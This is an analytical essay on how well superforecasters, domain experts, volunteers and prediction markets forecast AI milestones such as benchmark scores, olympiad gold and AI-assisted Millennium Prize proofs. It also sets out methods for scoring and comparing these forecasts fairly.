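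Cybench was the clearest miss among the benchmarks. Some respondents assumed that companies would be reluctant to publish high scores in hacking, and others thought the tasks were hard without looking at how quickly scores were rising. The survey also contributed to the error by giving the best score as 35%. The US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1, but Binksmith and colleagues didn't know that at the time.

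Some respondents extrapolated from the 71.7% that OpenAI had reported for o3, which may also have pushed forecasts for SWE-bench Verified too high. Binksmith and colleagues did not count that score because they understood it to be the best of five attempts, and the question allowed only one.

The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, and a bad starting figure again explains a good part of the error. The $4.7 billion starting figure included a number for OpenAI from August 2024, and the three companies' true total at the end of that year was closer to $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. The outdated number therefore accounts for roughly $6 billion of the $14 billion shortfall. The rest is because revenue grew nearly fivefold in a year, which even people who expected human-level AI by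 2030 had not predicted.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models could be. Respondents gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Epoch AI counts all three as having happened, which gives an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% every time. But OpenAI had replaced its rating system in April 2025, and Binksmith and colleagues wrote the next month that the weapons question would be impossible to settle. Excluding that question improves the average to 0.14, so the score depends on a decision about the rules, as it did with the olympiad contracts.

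### Why the volunteers did better

The obvious explanation is that they were forecasting only one year ahead. The XPT's participants were forecasting benchmark scores about two years away and an olympiad almost three years away. That is enough time for a new method to appear and for companies to build several generations of models on it. Forecasters in late 2022 had to imagine models that reason at length before answering, whereas by January 2025 OpenAI had released one and announced a better one.

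But a short horizon is not enough to make a forecast accurate. In August 2021, Hypermind's forecasters predicted the MATH score only ten months ahead and missed by 38 points. The volunteers who answered before o3 predicted FrontierMath a year ahead and missed by about 30 points. Both benchmarks were new and the best scores were very low, so forecasters had no trend to follow. People seem to forecast a benchmark reasonably well once its scores have started to rise, and most of the volunteers' questions were about benchmarks where that had already happened.

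The volunteers also knew how earlier forecasts had failed. After MATH and MMLU, predicting that a score would double or triple within a year no longer seemed eccentric. Steinhardt forecast the same two benchmarks in 2021 and 2022 and did better the second time, which suggests that this kind of experience helps.

It is harder to say how much the selection of the group contributed. AI Digest's readers follow the subject closely and mostly expect rapid progress, and a group with such optimistic views will look accurate whenever progress is fast. Their median date for AI that can do every human job better and more cheaply was 2030. For a much less demanding system, one that could pass a long Turing test and a few other exams, the median date was 2060 among the XPT's superforecasters and 2046 among its experts.

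The most optimistic volunteers did not do best, which suggests that optimism was not the main reason for the group's results. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored only slightly worse on the benchmarks than those who expected it later. Cotra reports in a review of her forecasts on Planned Obsolescence that she came third overall despite overestimating nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. Extra optimism did not help beyond some point, but the group as a whole may still have benefited from being more optimistic than the XPT's panels, because even its cautious members may have expected faster progress than a typical superforecaster did. Separating the effect of selection from that of timing would require asking different groups the same questions at the same time, as LEAP has done since 2025.

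Nobody asked the volunteers about the olympiad, though that question would have given the most useful comparison with the XPT. A benchmark score rises whenever any company publishes a better model, but a gold in July 2025 also required a company to make an attempt on particular days and a set of problems that suited AI. People who forecast FrontierMath well might still have greatly underestimated or overestimated the chance of a gold.

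At the beginning of 2026, Cotra gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to solve the hardest problem in that year's olympiad by the end of the year, and it did so in July, with perfect scores. When she made the forecast, AI had already won gold and the contest was about half a year away. The XPT's experts had a much harder task in 2022, when AI was still far from any olympiad medal.

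## Scoring markets and panels on the same question

Comparing the score of Cotra's 80% with that of the XPT experts' 8.6% would tell us almost nothing about who forecasts better, because the two forecasts were about different events and had very different horizons. Comparisons between markets and panels easily run into the same problem, and avoiding it takes five steps:

1. Match the wording, so that both forecasts are about the same event.
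2. Match the date, so that both forecasters could have known the same things.
3. Turn any forecast of a date into a probability for a fixed deadline.
4. Score both forecasts with the same rule, after combining individual answers in the same way.
5. Repeat this over many questions that somebody chose before anyone knew the answers.

### Matching the forecasts

A small difference in the deadline can reverse the outcome. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad by 2024?* copied the Christiano–Yudkowsky market with a deadline one year earlier and resolved No. A 40% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.36 on the 2025 version and 0.16 on the 2024 version (lower is better). One trader pointed out that "by 2024" could exclude the 2024 olympiad, and another explained that these markets all include the year named in the title.

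The dates of forecasts matter just as much. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) compares several groups' forecasts for the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. Hypermind's forecasters did worse than Steinhardt on MMLU, even though they had until 14 August 2022, four weeks after he published his own forecasts. Timing may also have hurt the XPT's superforecasters. Google published its Minerva result close to the deadline for the tournament's first forecasts, and Steinhardt suggests that the experts may simply have heard about it in time.

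Some questions ask for a date instead of a probability. Metaculus' olympiad question, whose rules a commenter quotes under *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, resolves to the day an AI reaches gold. A median answer of July 2026 means a 50% chance by then, but estimating the chance by July 2025 requires at least one more point on the forecasters' curve and a rule for interpolating between points. In October 2024, Metaculus users gave an open-source AI a 25% chance of winning gold by March 2025 and a 50% chance by July 2026. A straight line between those dates gives 31% for July 2025. But an AI can win only when there is a contest, so if the later date falls after the 2026 olympiad, the extra 25 percentage points are shared between the 2025 and 2026 contests. Splitting them evenly gives 37.5% for July 2025.

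Forecasts by year are easier to convert, because we can add up the years before the deadline. At some point after the 2023 olympiad, Manifold's *What will be the first year that an AI gets gold* had 7% on 2024 and 17% on 2025. That adds up to 24%, or 27% with the 3% left on 2023 in case somebody had kept a success secret. The Christiano–Yudkowsky market was at 31% at the time, and one trader who thought this too high was buying No. If two markets on the same site can differ by 4 to 7 points on nearly the same event, a gap of that size between a market and a panel means little.

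A group's apparent advantage can also come from how its answers are combined. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of earlier studies, examines the popular claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%. That figure compares the best method of combining the forecasters' answers with a thinly traded market among the analysts. When the forecasters also used a market, they did about as well as the analysts. Polls of forecasters generally did better than markets, so part of the 30% came from the method of combining answers.

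The choice of questions can also favour one side. In a Manifold comment about his olympiad forecast, Christiano mentioned that Yudkowsky had picked the subject on which they disagreed most. Christiano's error there was probably larger than on a typical question, so a score from that subject alone exaggerates how much worse his forecasts were than Yudkowsky's.

### The forecasts from 2022

The fairest comparison for the XPT's forecasts is a market price from the same months, June to October 2022. Manifold's downloadable price histories would give the exact figure. The table includes the nearest prices in published accounts, 40% in early 2022 and 31% after the 2023 olympiad. The last column shows each forecast's lead over the superforecasters' forecast in bits, the unit used in the Christiano–Yudkowsky wager.

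| Forecaster | Chance of gold by 2025 | Brier score | Bits ahead of superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.955 | 0 |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.846 | 1.8 |
| XPT domain experts | 8.6% | 0.835 | 1.9 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.706 | 2.8 |
| Manifold, after the 2023 olympiad | 31% | 0.476 | 3.8 |
| Manifold, early 2022 | 40% | 0.360 | 4.1 |
| Someone who always answers 50% | 50% | 0.250 | 4.4 |

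The two panel forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute. The experts gave the gold a probability of 8.6%, almost four times the superforecasters' 2.3%. By Brier score, the experts look only slightly better, by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. In bits the gap is large, at log₂(0.086/0.023), or about 1.9.

The experts' 1.9-bit lead is less certain than it looks, because the superforecasters' 2.3% could easily have been 4% or 1%, which would have made the lead 1.1 or 3.1 bits.

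Manifold did much better than either panel, and the missing price from summer 2022 is unlikely to change that. The experts would have scored better than Manifold only if its price had dropped below 8.6% during the tournament and then recovered.

However, a better score on one question does not necessarily mean a better forecast. If both AI models had scored one point lower, the ranking would have been reversed. The superforecasters would have scored 0.0005, the experts 0.007, and Manifold's 40% forecast 0.16.

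To see what it would take for Manifold to have made the better forecast, suppose that the true chance of gold, given what people could know in 2022, was *q*. A forecast of *f* then has an expected Brier score of

(*f* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The second term is the same for every forecaster, so the forecast closest to *q* scores best on average. The midpoint between the experts' 8.6% and Manifold's 40% is 24.3%, so Manifold's price was the better forecast only if the true chance of gold was above about 24%.

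Reasonable people still disagree about whether the low forecasts in 2022 were mistaken or merely unlucky. Christiano wrote shortly before the 2025 olympiad that AI's progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. If progress was unusually fast, a low forecast in 2022 could still have been sensible. But forecasts for MATH had proved far too low just as the XPT was starting, which suggests that forecasters' expectations were wrong.

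The 40% may also not have reflected anyone's considered opinion, since Manifold was new and betting against gold tied up mana for years. This doesn't change the score, but it matters when deciding whether to trust the next long-dated price.

### Prices from 2025

Manifold's later prices give very different scores. The any-AI market was at 77% on 31 January 2025, for a Brier score of 0.053. The Christiano–Yudkowsky market was at about 26% just before OpenAI's announcement in July, for a score of 0.548. Someone could therefore make markets look good or bad by choosing which price to report. The January price had one eighteenth of the superforecasters' error, while a 50% forecast would have scored better than the July price.

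Neither number is a fair comparison for the forecasts from 2022, because the XPT's participants could not have known about DeepMind's near miss or OpenAI's o3, and nobody asked them to update their answers.

We can roughly estimate how much of the gap is due to news. A rise from 40% to 77% multiplies the odds of gold by five. If the same news had multiplied the panels' odds by five, the experts would have gone from 8.6% to 32%, and the superforecasters from 2.3% to 11%. Their Brier scores would then have been 0.46 and 0.80. This assumes that both panels would have reacted as strongly as Manifold's traders did, and the two prices come from slightly different contracts. Still, it suggests that the experts would have closed much of the gap with the market, while the superforecasters would have remained far behind.

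Averaging the squared error over the whole life of a question is one way to avoid choosing a convenient day. A market that stood at 30% for two years and at 75% for the third year would score (0.49 + 0.49 + 0.06)/3, or 0.35, if the event happened. But this comparison is fair only if the other forecaster could also update throughout. Otherwise the market still gets credit for news that came out after the other forecast was made.

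### Comparisons over many questions

Several studies have applied at least some of the five steps to dozens of questions. Few of the questions they name are about AI, and their headline scores either combine AI with other subjects or leave it out.

*Predictive performance on Metaculus vs Manifold Markets*, by a Metaculus employee, is the cleanest comparison of two sites. It uses 64 Yes/No questions that a bot had copied from Metaculus to Manifold, so the wording matched. Averaged over only the period when both versions were open, the squared error was 0.084 for Metaculus and 0.107 for Manifold. Metaculus was more accurate on 48 of the 64 questions. A difference that consistent would be very unlikely if the two sites were equally accurate and the questions were independent.

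Many of the questions were about the war in Ukraine, though, so they were not independent. The person who ran the bot chose them by personal preference, mostly about Ukraine and subjects that interest the effective altruism movement. Metaculus also had far more forecasters on these questions than Manifold did, and a commenter said that some of the Manifold markets probably never had ten trades. The result may therefore reflect the small size of the markets more than betting as a method.

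Scott Alexander's yearly forecasting contests compare markets, superforecasters and a blog's general readers on the same questions. Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2022?* (2023) covers 508 participants and 61 questions for which market prices were available. Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2023?* (2024) covers 50 questions and about 3,300 participants who answered without seeing anyone else's forecasts, plus several hundred who could see them. A method's percentile is where it would have ranked among the participants.

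| | 2022 contest | 2023 contest |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 84th | 70th |
| Average of all participants | 84th | 95th |
| Average of superforecasters | 97th | Between 95th and 98th |
| Prediction markets (Manifold only in 2023) | 99.5th | 89th |
| Metaculus | | 99.5th |

In 2022 the markets beat all but two of the participants, but a year later Manifold did worse than a simple average of all participants' guesses. Market size cannot explain the worse result, since most of the 2022 prices came from Manifold markets with fewer than ten traders, while the 2023 markets averaged about 150. Alexander calculated that in 2023 Manifold did worse than the median of 150 randomly chosen participants would have, so trading seemed to make the forecasts worse.

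The 2022 comparison was also unfair to the participants, because they could spend at most five minutes on each question, while traders could spend as long as they liked. Traders could also skip questions they knew nothing about, which most participants did not do. Some participants were also trying to win rather than to be accurate. The 2022 winner expected people to underrate the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine, so he raised his forecasts for an invasion and for the inflation and market turmoil that would follow. He thought he would have done much worse than average if Russia had not invaded. The invasion decided several questions at once, and a single advance in AI might do the same.

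Someone at Manifold argued that the 2023 defeat should not count for much because the site had been much smaller at the start of that year and had improved since. But users trading in Manifold's own market on the 2024 contest put its chance of beating Metaculus at only 18%.

The 2022 American midterm elections also allow a comparison that includes Polymarket. In First Sigma's *What can we learn from scoring different election forecasts?*, Metaculus came first, followed by FiveThirtyEight's statistical models, then Manifold, then Polymarket and PredictIt. Arpitrage's *Loss for Prediction Markets in the Election* also puts Metaculus first but has Manifold slightly ahead of FiveThirtyEight. The order in the middle evidently depends on which races the scorer includes and how. First Sigma estimates that it would take 10 to 50 similar sets of results to be confident that the differences were real.

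Two projects tried to compare Polymarket with other sites over a wider range of subjects. Manifund's *Comparing forecasting platform accuracy* describes a set of 43 questions with matching rules on Polymarket, Metaculus and Manifold. The organisers were still finding errors in their data and had no results to report. An undergraduate planned to compare at least 150 pairs of contracts on Polymarket and Manifold, using prices from one week before resolution and leaving out pairs likely to depend on the same event. The student would calculate the difference in log scores for each pair, then flip the signs of these differences at random 10,000 times to see how often Polymarket would get as large a lead by chance if the sites were equally accurate. In 2025, Manifold traders gave a 44% chance that the test would show Polymarket to be significantly more accurate.

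### ForecastBench and the price as a yardstick

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to putting superforecasters, the public and markets on the same questions. It mainly tests how well AI models forecast, but the researchers also recruited people for comparison. They used 200 questions, 76 of them from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and a forecasting site run by RAND. The rest were about statistics such as share prices or the number of protests in a country.

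Thirty-nine superforecasters had nine days. They first worked alone on 20 questions each, then saw one another's answers and discussed them. Five hundred members of the public answered 20 questions each in a one-hour survey. The scores are for each group's median forecast:

| | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from markets and forecasting sites | 0.074 | 0.089 |
| Questions about statistics | 0.118 | 0.153 |
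| Overall | 0.096 | 0.121 |

The superforecasters' overall lead is too large to attribute to chance. But they had much more time and could learn from one another, so the study does not isolate the effect of skill. The members of the public in this study were also not traders.

These figures cannot show whether superforecasters beat markets, because many of the market questions had not resolved when Karger and colleagues computed the scores. For those questions, they scored each forecast by its squared distance from the latest market price. Suppose the price is 40% and the panel's forecast is 10%. The panel's provisional score is 0.09, while a forecaster who copied the market gets a perfect 0. If the event never happens, the panel's final score is 0.01 and the market's is 0.16.

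The method can't test whether the price itself is accurate, but it is still reasonable for its original purpose. If the price is close to the true chance, the formula above implies that the forecaster closest to the price also has the best expected score.

The updated version has a similar limitation. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, adjusts scores for question difficulty so that forecasters who answered different questions can be compared. For market questions, it uses the market's own Brier score as the measure of difficulty. Someone who scores 0.20 where the market scored 0.22 has therefore done better than someone who scores 0.05 where the market scored 0.04. This would be useful for comparing a market with panels that never answered the same questions, but it needs other forecasters who answered questions from both sets, and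 the result is less certain when there are few of them.

Bastani and colleagues also found that some AI models did well by copying the prices they had been shown. GPT-4.5 gave the exact market price on 26 of 122 questions. Human panels could do the same, so anyone comparing a panel with a market should record whether the panel had seen the price.

A provisional score based on market prices can also change sharply. In July 2024, a reader discussing Google DeepMind's silver-level result used Manifold's 69% price to estimate that Yudkowsky would win more than half a bit from Christiano. Yudkowsky's expected gain was 0.69 × 1 − 0.31 × 0.13, or 0.65 bits. At the 26% price a year later, it would have been only 0.16 bits, but he won the full bit within days.

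### How many milestones would be enough

Suppose we compare a market and a panel on a series of questions, and subtract the market's Brier score from the panel's each time. The average difference is 0.05 in the market's favour, with a standard deviation of 0.25. With *n* independent questions, the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 × 0.25/√*n* on either side of the average. It excludes zero when

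*n* > (1.96 × 0.25/0.05)² ≈ 96.

Even a study with 96 questions has only about a 50% chance of detecting a true market advantage of 0.05. The average advantage it measures will fall below 0.05 about half the time, and the interval will then include zero. Raising the chance to 80% takes about 196 questions.

The difference between the two scores can realistically have a standard deviation of 0.25 when the forecasters disagree strongly. With Manifold at 40% and the experts at 8.6%, the market scores 0.475 better than the experts if the event happens and 0.153 worse if it does not. If such events happen 30% of the time, the standard deviation is 0.29 and the market's average advantage is only 0.035.

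A smaller sample can be enough to detect a difference between two sources that nearly always agree. In the comparison of Metaculus and Manifold, the reported significance implies that the differences had a standard deviation of only about 0.045, so 64 questions were enough to clearly detect an average difference of 0.023. By contrast, *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) describes a test in which 64 markets were too few to distinguish an AI forecasting system from market prices.

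The same review shows why it helps to repeat a comparison. Metaculus compared a team of its best human forecasters with a team of the best AI systems in four successive quarters, and the humans led every time. But the 95% interval for the last quarter of 2024 ran from −18.8 to 1.0, where negative numbers favour the humans, so that quarter alone would not have established which team was better.

AI milestones have a further problem, which is that their outcomes are related. If the differences on any two questions have a correlation of *r*, then *n* questions are worth only

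*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.1, 96 questions are worth about nine. Adding more hardly helps, because even an unlimited number would be worth only ten. In that case no list of milestones, however long, could reliably detect an advantage of 0.05.

A small sample of related questions can be misleading, as the four AI results from the XPT show. If we treat each result as an event that happened, the experts' Brier scores are better than the superforecasters' by 0.20 on MATH, 0.30 on MMLU, 0.32 on QuALITY and 0.12 on the olympiad. The average difference is 0.24, and a standard test gives a 95% interval of 0.09 to 0.38, so the experts' advantage looks conclusive after only four questions.

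They have not, because the test assumes that the four results are independent, but better language models contributed to all of them. A more basic flaw is that the three benchmark questions ask whether AI would score at least as high as it did, which nobody could have asked before the scores were known. The answer is therefore always Yes, and whoever expected faster progress is bound to win.

Spreading the milestones over time would help if different advances decide the outcomes in different years. Suppose there are ten milestones a year, with a correlation of 0.1 within each year and none between years. Each year then counts as about five independent questions, so it would take 18 years to collect 96. If the correlation within a year is 0.5, it would take more than 50 years.

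More varied questions might shorten the wait. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* examines a set of questions entirely about AI and finds that the biggest surprises concerned computing power, economic indicators, and scores on text and image benchmarks, with no obvious common cause. Some of those forecasts were much too optimistic. A list that mixes company revenues, chips and robots with mathematics contests should therefore give more independent evidence than the same number of benchmark scores, and be less likely to reward a forecaster just for expecting everything to happen soon.

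## Forecasts that AI would help solve a Millennium Prize problem

The Clay Mathematics Institute announced the seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000. By the summer of 2025 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in 2002.

AI then helped solve two more within three months. In September 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid motion. Quanta Magazine explains that mathematicians had long wondered whether the equations allow a tiny part of a fluid to start flowing infinitely fast, and the model proved that they do. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* counts this as the second Millennium problem to be solved.

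On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, wrote on his website, "I believe I have, working with Claude, discovered a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis" (quoted in Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). The hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, limits how far the number of primes can stray from a simple estimate. Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, instead of an ordinary paper. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several checking programs had found every step valid, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

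### The panel and its question

A year before these proofs, experts, superforecasters and the public had all answered the same question about such an event in the same weeks, so their forecasts can be compared directly. They did so for the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025 and plans to run for at least three years. About once a month, the members answer five or six questions on subjects such as electricity, medicine, jobs and AI benchmarks.

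*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The experts are computer scientists, economists, AI industry staff and policy researchers. Experts earn about $167 per survey, superforecasters $83 and members of the public $8, and there are prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued explanations. In the first three surveys, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each, the median superforecaster 90 and the median member of the public 29.

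Experts who agree to take part may differ from those who decline. For example, 28% of the experts who responded had ties to the effective altruism movement, compared with 14% of those invited. The organisers corrected for this by giving respondents with these ties less weight, which barely changed the results.

LEAP's second survey ran from 18 August to 15 September 2025, with 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public (*Wave 2*, 2025). Respondents first estimated the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. At least one of the experts was a mathematician, but the organisers had not specifically recruited mathematicians.

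| Deadline | Experts' lower quartile | Experts' median | Experts' upper quartile | Chance at the historical rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2027 | 3% | 10% | 20% | 9% |
| 31 December 2030 | 10% | 20% | 50% | 19% |
| 31 December 2040 | 30% | 60% | 81% | 46% |

Superforecasters and the public gave largely similar forecasts for all three dates. The experts disagreed a good deal among themselves. A tenth of them gave AI at least a 44.5% chance by 2027, and another tenth gave it no more than 10% even by 2040.

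The last column is a benchmark that assumes solutions keep arriving at the rate of the first 25 years, when mathematicians solved one of the problems. At that rate, the chance of at least one solution in the next *t* years is 1 − e^(−*t*/25), which is 9% for the 2.3 years from the survey to the end of 2027. The experts' medians for 2027 and 2030 are almost identical to this benchmark. A forecaster could have reached them by assuming that AI would not speed up solutions to these problems before 2030, but would help substantially with any solution that came.

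If the 2026 proofs count, the experts' medians get Brier scores of 0.81, 0.64 and 0.16 (lower is better). The same proofs decide all three scores, so they are not three separate results. The first score alone is weak evidence of a mistake.

The timing makes the forecast look worse. If the 10% was spread evenly over the period, the experts gave only about a 4% chance of a solution within the first year, roughly when the Navier–Stokes proof arrived. A straight line between their forecasts for 2030 and 2040 reaches 50% in about 2038. Two solutions in 15 months are less surprising than they would be if they were unrelated, because both came from the same rapid improvement in AI.

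### What the forecasters argued

People with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In January 2025 he said that his company was close to solving a Millennium problem, later identified as Navier–Stokes, and would do it within a year or a year and a half. The solution took about 20 months and came from a different company. People with low forecasts mostly ignored or dismissed such statements. One expert quoted the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who thought in June 2025 that AI was still "very far away" from contributing anything serious. It was sensible to discount Hassabis's prediction because he had a commercial reason to sound optimistic, but he also knew things about unpublished research that the panel did not.

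The optimists saw the olympiad golds of July 2025 as evidence of how quickly AI was improving at mathematics. A mathematician on the panel objected that olympiad problems take gifted students an afternoon and can be solved with known techniques, while someone can spend a whole career on a Millennium problem without solving it. Several others pointed out that AI could solve fewer than 10% of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

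These were good reasons to think that an olympiad gold was not enough. Many sceptics went further and argued that language models could not produce the necessary ideas, so researchers would first have to invent a new kind of AI. The proofs of 2026 are strong evidence against that view, although a mathematician guided the work on the Riemann hypothesis. Some optimists had argued that mathematics suits AI because proofs can be checked, and Alpöge's proof was checked within a day of its release.

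Even in 2026, a forecaster could have found support for either side. Anthropic described an earlier attempt at the Riemann hypothesis in which a research version of Claude failed to find a proof. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of a certain function, and mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of them behave as Riemann expected. Claude raised this minimum to 67.2%, a remarkable advance on decades of work, but the hypothesis remained unproven for almost a third of the zeros.

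Another common argument for a low forecast was that the prize's rules made a Yes by 2027 or 2030 almost impossible, however good AI became. Someone who saw a 50% chance of a proof by 2027, but only a 20% chance that it would count in time, would have answered 10%. The panel's median may therefore understate what its members expected from AI.

### Which deadlines the proofs meet

Both proofs appeared more than a year before the first deadline, so in the ordinary sense of the question the answer is Yes for all three dates. For a formal Yes, Murphy and colleagues also require credible reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute that AI has found a solution, or that people have found one and testify to substantial help from AI. Without such reports, the formal answer is No.

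The rule does not mention the prize, so the respondents who relied on the prize's timetable probably misread the rule. The prize can come years after a solution. According to Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), a committee considers an award only after the solution has appeared in a refereed journal or similar publication, at least two more years have passed, and mathematicians have broadly accepted the solution. Perelman put his proof online in 2002, and the Institute awarded the prize in 2010.

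| Deadline | A proof exists | The Institute reports a solution | The Institute awards a prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | Yes | Possible | Impossible because of the two-year wait |
| End of 2030 | Yes | Likely | Possible if publication comes by the end of 2028 |
| End of 2040 | Yes | Very likely | Likely |

If the Riemann proof takes as long to earn the prize as Perelman's did, the award will come in about 2034. It could take longer, because a journal would presumably want a paper that people can read, and Alpöge has released only code.

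The Clay Mathematics Institute's statements so far are open to interpretation. In September 2026, its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) described the problem as "apparently" settled and the prize process as "deliberately unhurried". On 4 December, its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) called the announcement of a formally verified Riemann proof a moment of "enormous historic significance", but warned that reaching a "rigorous human understanding" of the proof would be arduous. A lenient judge could treat either statement as a report that someone has found a solution, while a strict one would wait for the Institute to declare a problem solved, which it has almost 13 months to do before the first deadline.

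If people found the solution with AI's help, three out of five mathematicians in the relevant field would also have to agree that AI's part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI". Alpöge says he steered the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to the summary of his account in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

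That suggestion sounds original and important. Nobody can test whether Alpöge would have managed without it, but 167 years of failed attempts make that unlikely. The code is a less certain case. Williams thinks it is probably longer than all the Lean people have ever written, so no human could have produced it alone. But the five mathematicians might not regard translating an argument into Lean as original.

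The Navier–Stokes proof should qualify more easily, because OpenAI's own model found it. Mathematicians had exchanged rumours about the proof's origins before the announcement, but OpenAI denied all the allegations, according to Scientific American. One solved problem is enough for a Yes, so a dispute over either proof would matter only if the other also failed to count.

### The nearest questions on Metaculus

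Metaculus has several questions on the Millennium problems, but none of those below matches LEAP's question in both wording and deadline. The most useful forecasts also date from December 2024 and January 2025, seven to nine months before LEAP's survey.

Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* has the same deadline as LEAP's first forecast but also counts solutions that people find without AI. Its 182 forecasters gave a 58% chance. Metaculus' *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* is the closest to LEAP's forecasts in subject but has no deadline, and its 225 forecasters gave a 40% chance.

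Multiplying the two probabilities gives a rough forecast for LEAP's event. If AI had a 40% chance of being responsible for the next solution, regardless of when it came, the chance of an AI solution before 2028 was 0.58 × 0.40, or 23%. That is more than twice the LEAP experts' 10%, and would get a Brier score of 0.59 instead of 0.81.

The 23% could be too high or too low. An early solution leaves AI less time to improve, so AI's share of solutions before 2028 should be below 40%. But LEAP also counts human solutions with substantial help from AI, which should raise the figure. The gap is more striking because LEAP's respondents made their forecasts after the olympiad golds, while the Metaculus forecasters made theirs before.

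Forecasts on a third question fit the same pattern, despite its much stricter rules. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires the AI to work on its own and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Forecasters still gave this a 39% chance of happening before 2030, almost double the 20% that LEAP experts gave for the end of 2030. The median date on Metaculus was December 2033. Only 14 people had answered, though, so a few enthusiasts could account for the difference.

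| Forecast | Probability | Main difference from LEAP's question | Effect of the 2026 proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, by the end of 2027 | 10% | | Yes if the Clay Institute reports a solution in time |
| Metaculus, any solution before 2028 | 58% | AI need not be involved | Yes if a proof alone is enough |
| Metaculus, next solution by AI | 40% | No deadline | Probably Yes, because of Navier–Stokes |
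| Metaculus, independent AI before 2030 | 39% | No human guidance, and a journal must publish | Probably not the Riemann proof, perhaps Navier–Stokes |

Metaculus' older question *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* (2023) had a deadline of July 2025 and resolved No. The final forecast of 0.1% has an almost perfect Brier score, but that means little because hardly any time was left by then. If the deadline had been 15 months later, the same forecast would have received nearly the worst possible score.

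Rules can also change which year wins. Mantic's *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, apparently a copy of a Manifold market, requires either a peer-reviewed paper or a submission that the Clay Institute has officially accepted. The Institute does not take submissions directly, according to Naru News, so in practice traders have to wait for a journal to publish the proof. If AI solves a problem in 2026 but the paper comes out in 2027, someone who bet on 2026 could lose.

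### Did the groups finish in the same order?

Superforecasters, domain experts and the public gave similar answers on whether AI would help solve a Millennium Prize problem, so none of them deserves much more credit than the others. In the 2022 forecasts of olympiad gold, by contrast, superforecasters gave the lowest probability, domain experts a higher one and Manifold's traders the highest.

The old pattern does appear elsewhere in LEAP. On average, experts gave a 23% chance to a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030, and superforecasters gave 14%. Murphy and colleagues find that the two groups mostly agree, and that experts usually expect more progress where they differ. Medicine is an exception. Superforecasters expected drugs discovered with AI to make up 45% of sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, while experts expected 25%.

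Forecasts on the Millennium problems may have agreed because everyone read in the same background note that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven. People who know little else about a question tend to start from a figure like that. Superforecasters may also have become less sceptical about AI since 2022.

The panel's members agreed but were still inaccurate, and the panel's survey two rounds later had a similar problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the top score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so the new model had solved five, while earlier models had solved a combined three.

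A crowd of volunteers may again have expected more from AI than the selected panels did, which was the other half of the olympiad pattern. The Metaculus forecasts were higher than LEAP's even though they were older. But the questions differed, nobody had money at stake, and the 58% covered solutions by people as well as AI. A fair test of the betting public would need a price from August or September 2025 on a contract with LEAP's deadline and a similar rule for AI's contribution.
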